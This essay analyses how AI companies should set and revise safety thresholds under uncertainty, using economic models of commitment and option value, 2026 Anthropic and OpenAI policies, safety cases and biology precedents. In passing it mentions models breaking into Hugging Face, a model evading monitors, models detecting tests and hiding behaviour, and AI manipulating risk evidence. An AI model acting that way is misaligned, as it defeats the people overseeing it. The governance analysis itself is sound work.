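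In the full model, which has many levels of need, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. Beyond some point, the later self wants to spend more than the earlier self would approve, however great the need, so claiming a greater need should no longer allow more spending. Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to caps on government spending. The equivalent for an AI company would be a threshold that staff could tighten freely but loosen only up to a fixed limit.

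Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected the original paper's conclusion that, with two levels of need, the best arrangement never has to destroy value. They showed that it sometimes must, because a wasteful penalty can discourage false claims of need. This matters for AI companies because the usual penalty for abandoning a threshold is lost credibility, which nobody else gains.

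### A price for breaking the rule

A rule can also allow exceptions but attach a penalty to them. In a 1992 model by the economist Susanne Lohmann, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This keeps inflation low on average, but the banker does too little to help when the economy suffers a shock. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but suffers a penalty if it uses that power. In ordinary times the penalty outweighs the benefit of dismissal, so the banker can ignore complaints. When a shock is extreme, the banker knows that the government would accept the penalty, and gives way to avoid being dismissed.

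The penalty for using an escape clause has to be high enough to stop the government from interfering for convenience but low enough that it would accept the penalty in a real emergency. Anthropic's old escape clause had no such penalty, because the company decided for itself whether the conditions applied and nobody else could penalize it for using the clause.

Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, considered a situation closer to that of AI companies, where policymakers understand neither how the economy works nor how likely different shocks are. Waiting until they know enough to write a complete rule would be harmful, because rare shocks need a response now. Flood and Isard favored a simple rule that outsiders can check, combined with some discretion. In their argument, discretion alone would be enough if policymakers weren't seriously tempted to break their promises.

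### When to give a rule its content

Many AI thresholds formally allow no exceptions but still leave the hard question until later. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because drivers know what it requires before they set out, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was excessive.

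By this definition, Anthropic's phrase "significantly assist" is a standard. The company can therefore use a good deal of discretion without amending its policy, and a count of published amendments will not reflect this.

Rules usually take more work to write than standards, because somebody has to work out the answers in advance. Standards take more work to use, because people have to guess what they require and somebody has to decide each case. A rule is therefore worth the effort when the same situation comes up often. Few companies reach the highest AI thresholds, and they do so rarely and with very different models, which favors a standard. But the people building safeguards need to know early what the company will require, which favors a rule.

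Kaplow also separates when a rule is set from how complex it is. Rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones mainly because most rules are simple. A company could write a detailed threshold that treated different kinds of evidence differently. Before it understands the risk, though, it doesn't know which details to include, so its choice is usually between a simple rule now and a better one later.

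### What waiting is worth

Environmental economists have worked out the value of waiting for better information. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can be a reason to restrict an irreversible project, such as clearing a forest, even if its expected benefits are positive.

Suppose a company can publish a model's weights now or a year from now. Publishing now brings a benefit of 3 in the first year. After that, publication has an 80% chance of bringing a further benefit of 10 and a 20% chance of causing harm of 30, for an expected benefit of 8 − 6 = 2. Publishing now is therefore worth 5 in total. If the company will learn nothing by waiting, publishing next year is worth only 2, so it should publish now. But if it will know by next year whether the model is harmful, it should wait, because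 it can then publish only in the good case, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

In this example, waiting beats publishing because the harm it avoids, 0.2 × 30 = 6, exceeds the first-year benefit of 3. The value of being able to use later information is called quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that it is never negative but doesn't always justify delay. If the first-year benefit had been 7, the company should have published at once.

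The argument depends on information arriving whether or not the company goes ahead, just as scientists can study a forest without clearing it. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with cases where people learn only by acting. An oil company may have to drill before it knows whether there is oil, so the prospect of learning is a reason to drill at least a little. AI companies face both situations. They can test whether a model helps amateurs make weapons before they release it, but they may discover how people actually misuse it only by giving some of them access. Limited release, like OpenAI's decision to give a small group full access to Astra, serves the same purpose as exploratory drilling.

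Waiting is useless if the uncertainty won't shrink. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the right to postpone an investment has value only because the investor expects to learn something in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that delay can do permanent damage. Governments that postpone climate action avoid spending money they can't recover, but they also allow warming they may be unable to reverse.

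The same logic applies to writing rules, because a binding commitment is hard to undo. Haubrich and Ritter's *Commitment as Irreversible Investment* (1992) considers a bank regulator who can promise never to rescue failing banks. Refusing rescues is better in good times, but in a crisis it could start a panic. In their example, times are good in the first period and equally likely to be good or bad in the second.

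| Regulator's choice | First period | Second period, if good | Second period, if bad | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to being tough now | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0 | 9.3 |
| Stay flexible, decide next period | 4.2 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| Stay flexible forever | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.4 |

A regulator who considered only committing now or never committing would commit, since 9.3 is more than 8.4. But the regulator can also commit later, which makes waiting slightly better. Waiting avoids the regret the regulator would feel in a crisis, the gap between 4.2 and 0. How well toughness works in a good second period doesn't affect this comparison, because a regulator who waits can still be tough then. A rule that covered every possible situation would leave nothing to regret, so there would be no reason to delay it.

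This is a good argument against fixing an exact capability threshold for a danger that researchers are just beginning to measure. But it assumes that the regulator will be as willing to commit later as it is now. An AI company may become less willing, because the money at stake grows as its models approach the threshold.

### An illustration with numbers

A small model can combine these ideas. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of the economists above proposed it.

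Suppose a company can place its threshold on a scale of dangerous ability. A higher threshold is looser because a model can do more before safeguards become necessary. The company's early best guess is 0, and the right position varies around it with variance *s*². Later evidence removes a share *r* of this variance, but the company's wishes lead it to set the threshold *b* points looser than the evidence supports. The loss from a misplaced threshold is the square of its distance from the right position, so being 10 points off gives a loss of 100 and being 20 points off gives a loss of 400.

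If the company keeps its early line, the average cost is *s*². If it uses discretion, the average cost is (1 − *r*)*s*² + *b*², where the first term is the uncertainty that remains and the second is the effect of the company's lean. Discretion is better only if *b*² is less than *r* × *s*².

If *s* = 10 and *b* = 6, the fixed line has an expected loss of 100. Discretion has an expected loss of 75 + 36 = 111 if later evidence removes a quarter of the variance, and 50 + 36 = 86 if it removes half. Discretion is therefore better only when the evidence removes more than 36% of the variance. For a company with half the lean, the evidence would need to remove only more than 9%. For a company with a lean of 10 or more, discretion would never be better, however much the company learned.

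Other arrangements fall between these two. One lets the company tighten the threshold freely but never loosen it. Another, modeled on the minimum-savings rule, also lets it loosen the threshold up to a limit. A third, loosely based on Lohmann's central bank, lets it move the threshold anywhere if it accepts a penalty of 144.

| Arrangement | Average cost if evidence removes 25% of the variance | Average cost if it removes 50% |
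|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | 100 | 100 |
| Full discretion | 111 | 86 |
| Free to tighten, never to loosen | 95 | 85 |
| Free to tighten, and to loosen up to the best limit | 94 | 77 |
| Override for 144, paid as a fine | 95 | 83 |
| Override for 144, paid in destroyed credibility | 112 | 113 |

In this model, letting a company tighten its line later is always better than keeping the line fixed. A company biased toward a loose line will tighten it only when the evidence is strong enough to overcome that bias, so its tightening is good evidence that the line was too loose. The best limit on loosening depends on how much the company will learn. That limit is about 5 points above the original line if the evidence removes half the variance, and less than 2 points if it removes a quarter.

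An override costs 144, so the company pays for one only when it wants to move the line by more than 12 points (12² = 144). It already wants a line 6 points looser than the evidence supports, so it will loosen the line when the evidence supports a shift of more than 6 points, but tighten it only when the evidence supports a shift of more than 18. When the evidence removes half the variance, the company loosens the line about 20% of the time and tightens it about 0.5% of the time. Because of the price, it doesn't make small changes that mostly reflect its lean. If the price is a fine, the expected loss is therefore 83, compared with 86 when the company can move the line for free.

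A fine moves money from the company to somebody else, so the world as a whole loses nothing, but lost credibility is a real loss because later promises do less good. If the full price of 144 is a real loss each time the company overrides its line, the average cost rises by about 29, making this arrangement the worst in the right-hand column. Full discretion is better once about a tenth of the price is a real loss, and even the fixed line is better once the share passes 57%. How much credibility companies lose is uncertain, but the calculation suggests that they should use a penalty that somebody else receives, if they can arrange one, rather than rely on damage to their reputation.

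### How much the company will learn in time

In the model, flexibility is valuable only because of what the company will learn before it has to decide. Poor understanding of a danger doesn't by itself justify flexibility, because an early guess can be very uncertain and still be the best available when the decision is due. Evidence about whether AI models help amateurs make weapons, for example, has arrived slowly. A company that revises its policy after two years of such research may have removed much of the uncertainty, but one that reinterprets a test two weeks before a launch has probably removed very little, and its bias toward launching is likely to be strongest then.

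It may therefore make sense to give the same company discretion over one decision but not another. In the model, it is better to let the company revise a threshold at scheduled reviews, far from any release, and hold it to the existing one between reviews. Reducing the lean can also help as much in the model as improving the evidence. If outside reviewers halved the lean to 3, discretion would produce a loss of 84, less than under the fixed line, even if the evidence removed only a quarter of the variance.

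### What one-sided loosening reveals

An unbiased company facing the same barrier to overriding its thresholds would loosen and tighten them equally often, about 4.5% of the time each. Loosening 20% of the time and tightening 0.5% of the time is therefore what we would expect from bias. The published record also contains more than twice as many loosening changes as tightening ones.

But an honest company would produce the same pattern if it had set its early line 6 points too strict as a precaution. If it wanted to move the line whenever the evidence put the right position more than 12 points away, it would loosen the line about 20% of the time and tighten it about 0.5% of the time.

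The two cases call for opposite remedies. The honest company's fixed line would cost 136 and discretion only 50, so holding it to the early line would make things worse. An outsider can't tell the two companies apart by counting their revisions. Someone would have to check whether each revision went further than the evidence justified.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the company applies a fixed line honestly. If the pressure to release biases the test results, as Karnofsky argues it can, the lean affects the fixed line too. If the whole lean of 6 appeared in the results, the fixed line would cost 100 + 36 = 136, and discretion would be better however little the company learned. If half of it appeared, the fixed line would cost 109, only slightly less than the 111 that discretion costs when the evidence removes a quarter of the variance. The advantage of a rule therefore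 depends heavily on who runs the tests.

The model also leaves out the effect that Kydland and Prescott identified. Nobody in it builds a safeguard, plans a budget or holds back a rival AI model because they expect the company to keep its threshold fixed. Including these people would strengthen the case for a fixed threshold, provided they believed the company's promise, but fewer of them will believe a company that has already broken such a promise.

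The model also leaves out irreversible harm. In it, a line that is too loose is no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount, and the company can recover from either. If a loose line could lead to a catastrophe, mistakes in that direction would be far worse, and the best line would be lower than the best guess. That risk favors limits on loosening the line over limits on tightening it, and it favors waiting before an irreversible step such as publishing a model's weights. It doesn't automatically favor a fixed line, because good evidence also matters more when mistakes are serious.

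Finally, the model contains only one company. If a careless rival would soon release a similar AI model, a strict line adds less safety than the calculation assumes, and the best place for a company to set its line depends partly on what its rivals do. A company can't predict their behavior years ahead, but it may be able to observe some of it later, which favors discretion or a rule with conditions about rivals. But a fixed line can become more valuable if several companies adopt the same one, because each loses less by keeping it when the others are held back too.

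## Ways to commit while the risks are still unclear

A company can commit early to what it already understands, such as who will review a model or how long a new model must wait, and decide the rest when it has evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI tried or proposed versions of this in 2026.

| Design | What the company fixes now | What it leaves open | Cost it avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules for existing models only | Safeguards for abilities its models already have | Safeguards for later models | Promising protection that nobody can build |
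| Procedures and disclosure | When it reports, what it covers and who sees it | Whether to go ahead | Pressure on staff to deny that a model is dangerous |
| Safety cases | A duty to argue that the next step is safe | Which safeguards the argument relies on | Effort spent on a named safeguard that is no longer the best one |
| Short waits | The length of the wait and what it rules out | What happens afterwards | An open-ended pause based on a mistake |
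| Shared limits that can move | That every leading company accepts a limit | Where the limit is at any time | Losing ground to careless rivals |

Each design can fail, usually in the part the company has left open.

### Detailed rules for existing models only

In 2023 Anthropic planned to define each safety level before it trained any model at the level below. In its April 2026 policy, it promises less detail, listing specific controls only for the models it already has. For more capable models, it describes the dangerous ability and the argument a developer should be able to make, because it found lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid".

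A company that waits until a model arrives to write its safeguard requirement won't promise a safeguard that turns out to be impossible, and it will know more when it writes the requirement. But some safeguards take much longer to build than others. Anthropic's filters for weapons requests were ready about two years after it started work on ASL-3, while it expected protection against state-backed hackers to need several years of planning. A company that waits starts the slowest safeguards too late. It also writes the requirement when it has the strongest reason to choose an easy one, as OpenAI did when it set its security standards for Astra after it already had the model.

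A company can avoid part of this problem by committing to the work instead of the result. For example, Anthropic can keep its promise to fund ambitious security research even if nobody yet knows how much security will be enough. A company can also add smaller steps. In its July policy, Anthropic accepts that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research, with lighter requirements. If it had set one at 1.5 times the normal pace of progress and attached an outside review, the later dispute over whether the true figure was just below or just above 2 would have mattered much less, because the review would already have been under way.

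### Procedures and disclosure

Anthropic's Risk Reports and Roadmap commit the company to a way of making decisions but leave the decisions open. The April policy adds other promises of this kind. Within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company adds significant risk, Anthropic will publish a discussion of the risk. It will report any important change to the safeguards it has described. It will also review decisions it made between reports to use models internally, and say whether they still seem reasonable. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns.

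A company can sensibly commit to reporting procedures years ahead, because it understands its own reporting much better than it understands biological weapons. Outsiders can also see whether a report came out on time. Karnofsky wants goals to be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning that the company would still be glad it had set them if events took an unexpected turn. When Anthropic staff wrote the company's Roadmap, they asked under what circumstances they might regret committing to each goal. Procedures are easier to commit to without regret than capability thresholds, since an honest account of a model's safeguards is useful whether or not the model proves dangerous.

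The obvious objection is that Anthropic judges itself. It sets the Roadmap's goals and decides whether it has met them. Its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. About once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right, so Anthropic could pass by publishing unconvincing reports on time. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy requires Anthropic's reports to be good. He expects outsiders to compare companies' reports and embarrass the companies with the worst ones, which will work only if several companies publish them.

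Disclosure works best when someone outside the company can see the unedited version, as METR did with Anthropic's August report. Anthropic's rules exclude reviewing organizations with a financial stake in the company and individual reviewers with close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers receive a nearly complete report and may criticize it publicly as long as they protect confidential information.

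However, Anthropic selects the reviewers, and it has to seek a full review only in the narrow case described earlier. Because its November announcement about the AI research threshold relied on expected progress, the company could argue that a report on its present models doesn't need a full review. Requiring a review of every report would close this gap and burden the company far less than a pause.

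### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organized argument, strong enough to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to write a safety case for each installation, which can't operate until the regulator accepts the case.

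A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a model in training can't cause serious harm outside the company. The developer divides this into smaller claims, such as that the model can't reach the internet and that staff would notice if it tried, and supports each with evidence. If a better safeguard appears, the developer can replace the old one and rewrite that part of the argument. Under a fixed list of safeguards, the developer would have to keep the old one or amend the policy.

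OpenAI moved in this direction after its models broke into Hugging Face. In August it described its safety rules as outdated and started rewriting them (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

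卜 explains in the Chinese-language article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* how OpenAI's safety review of training runs is meant to work. The team behind a run argues that it has trained the model to behave well, contained it and set up monitoring that would catch misbehavior. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can stop the run. If somebody later finds a flaw that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must start a procedure for pausing all training that depends on that argument.

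OpenAI also included a rule that training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. A rigid rule suits this case because the trigger is easy to detect, a false alarm does little harm, and the people on duty might otherwise persuade themselves that the alert could wait. The company doesn't need to know in advance which dangerous ability will cause an alert.

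The rest of the process depends on how strong a safety argument has to be. Suppose a company estimates a 10% chance that its training has failed to give a model safe goals, a 10% chance that a misbehaving model could escape containment, and a 10% chance that monitors would miss it. If these failures are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that the model can recognize tests and conceal its behavior, which would defeat all three safeguards at once. The chance that all three fail rises to about 2.1%, roughly 21 times as high, although no single safeguard looks much worse. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence, which would create this kind of shared failure.

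People can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its recent safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with about thirty years of service must be safe, so they treated the work as paperwork, and outside advisers approved it. An AI company that has released a dozen models without disaster could easily make the same assumption.

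OpenAI's written dissent directly remedies this, but the dissenter and the leaders with a veto all work for the company. An offshore operator, by contrast, has to persuade a regulator who gains nothing when the platform opens. A requirement that covered only training runs would also have missed the July breach, which happened during a test. OpenAI has since gone further, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

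### Short waits

On November 30 Amodei announced an experiment in slowing AI's contribution to its own development. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the promise that, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic "will not apply that model to research aimed at improving" the abilities of future ones. Amodei presented this as a first small step towards a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

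Anthropic has fixed a number of days, which requires no judgment about how dangerous the model is. But it has left its staff to decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving abilities. The second can be hard to judge, because a researcher who uses the new model to find faults in training tasks might be making the next model safer, more capable or both.

The wait currently delays research only slightly because staff can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take 14 ÷ 1.2 = 11.7 days with the new one, so Anthropic loses a little over two days. If the new model would double the speed, Anthropic loses seven days. The delay therefore grows as AI contributes more to research, which is when slowing down matters most, but it can never exceed 14 days per model. The effect would be large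 only if AI could produce a better successor every couple of weeks, because the wait could then double the length of each cycle.

Häggström calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop. He supposes, optimistically, that Claude is six generations from the level he fears. Six waits would then add at most 84 days, or 42 if each new model would have doubled the speed of research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. For legislation, Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Six 90-day waits would add 540 days, which is long enough to matter and probably too long for one company to accept alone.

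The 14-day wait is also short compared with the time outsiders need. Anthropic gives its external reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report, and METR spent about eleven weeks on its autumn assessment. In 14 days the company's own staff might find a serious fault, but hardly anyone else could. The wait can also end without the model passing any test, so a model with unresolved problems could be in use on day 15 unless somebody decided otherwise.

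A company can let a short limit with an end date expire without breaking a promise, whereas Anthropic had to publicly withdraw its open-ended pledge to pause. But the company can also let a useful limit lapse without explaining why. Publishing the results of each wait, and what they imply for the length of the next one, would make it harder to drop the experiment quietly.

A less burdensome limit is also easier for rivals to copy. Amodei argues that responsible practices spread when companies compete for staff and customers who value them. He notes that Anthropic committed to letting evaluators work inside the company, and that a White House accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. This doesn't prove that Anthropic's example was the cause, but rivals would have been unlikely to copy a pause lasting years.

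### Shared limits that can move

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. If every leading company accepted the same limits, a careful company would not fall behind by obeying them. OpenAI says that pausing training in September came at "a real competitive cost".

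The limits would need a common measure, and OpenAI favors perplexity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed industry-wide limits based on it a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to the word or fragment that actually comes next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

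(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower scores are better.

Perplexity is a precise number that a company can calculate during training, before anyone uses the model. It is also more directly related to ability than the amount of training computation, because it reflects better training methods as well as larger training runs. But companies would have to agree on the same test text, keep it out of the training data, and allow for the different ways their models divide text into fragments. Reinforcement learning, good tools, or more time to think can also make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Limits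 on training computation don't account for the gains from tools and thinking time either.

According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Losing that ability is closer to the actual danger than a high general score, and OpenAI already has trouble with monitoring, since Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when told to. Companies would need a separate test for monitoring, because two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how easily people can follow their reasoning.

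Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair so far, but a movable limit can still restrain companies if they need new evidence and somebody else's agreement to move it. Without those conditions, a shared limit could be easier to loosen than a single company's. Rivals may criticize a company that weakens its own policy, but if they all reach a shared limit at about the same time, they all benefit from raising it.

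In a policy statement, OpenAI said it wanted mandatory national safety rules based on capability, and would meanwhile develop voluntary standards with other companies, with or without government support. It also backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Anthropic's policy goes further by recommending that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough, ideally under rules that different countries have coordinated. Government involvement would also help because companies that privately agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law.

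### Two limits from biology

Biologists have at least twice set limits before they understood the risks. In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, that laboratory *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, might escape carrying genes from a cancer virus, though nobody had seen this happen. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and recommended resuming most of the work under precautions matched to their best guess of the risk. They advised starting with the strongest protection and adjusting it as methods improved and researchers learned more.

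The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research on recombinant DNA, issued rules for it in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one like those used for the deadliest diseases. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The agency banned a few kinds of experiment, and laboratories that broke the rules could lose their grants.

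Evidence soon suggested that the risks were smaller than feared. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain, K-12, was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. The same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, which made it less likely that bacteria would produce working animal proteins by accident. In a direct test under strict containment, NIH scientists put DNA from a virus that infects mice into K-12 and fed the bacteria to mice, which didn't become infected. The NIH relaxed its rules in December 1978 and again in the early 1980s, until researchers could do most routine work in ordinary laboratories.

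The other limit concerns human embryos. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody should keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for research beyond 14 days after fertilization. Around then the first trace of the body's main axis appears, and an embryo can no longer split into twins. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. The limit barely restricted researchers at the time, because they couldn't yet keep embryos alive for much more than a week.

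In 2016 teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York reported that they had grown embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the 14-day limit. The rule held the first time scientists came close to it, but it now blocked research they could do, and calls to extend it grew. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer experiments from its list of prohibited work. It set no new limit, but called for public discussion and said that specialist reviewers could consider individual proposals where the public and the law supported such research. The society had no power over national law, so scientists in Britain still had to stop at 14 days.

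The DNA rules were easier to loosen than the embryo limit because they dealt with a danger that experiments could measure. When the danger proved smaller than scientists had feared, the reason for the strictest precautions disappeared. The embryo limit was a compromise between people who disagreed about what an embryo is owed, so no experiment could show that 14 days was too short. Scientists came to have more to gain by going further, which let critics argue that the scientists wanted to move the limit because they had reached it.

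The scientists at Asilomar had also said from the start that protection should change with the evidence, so relaxing the rules followed the original plan. Warnock's committee had offered no comparable test for extending the limit. Laboratories that wanted looser DNA rules also had to persuade the NIH, which revised them after public hearings. The government added more people from outside the field to the agency's advisory committee. The NIH was not entirely neutral, since it promoted the research it regulated and scientists had a strong voice in its decisions, and some critics thought it moved too fast.

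Anthropic had also announced from the beginning that its policy would change, but in February 2026 it was still accused of breaking its word. This was partly because of what its employees had told people, and partly because its reason for the change was different from the NIH's. The NIH relaxed its rules because the experiments looked safer. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause mainly because it didn't expect rivals to pause too, and it didn't claim that dangerous models had become less dangerous. Its 2024 downgrade of the self-replication threshold, which drew far less protest, was closer to the DNA case because it rested on a lower estimate of the danger.

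OpenAI likewise expects the shared limits it proposes to loosen. To follow the DNA example, companies would also have to say in advance what evidence would justify each step, and leave the decision to somebody who doesn't profit from it. Even then, evidence about AI would be harder to build on. K-12 was the same organism in 1980 as in 1976, so each experiment added to what biologists knew about it. An AI company replaces its model every few months, so a finding that one model is safe gives much weaker grounds for relaxing the limit on the next.
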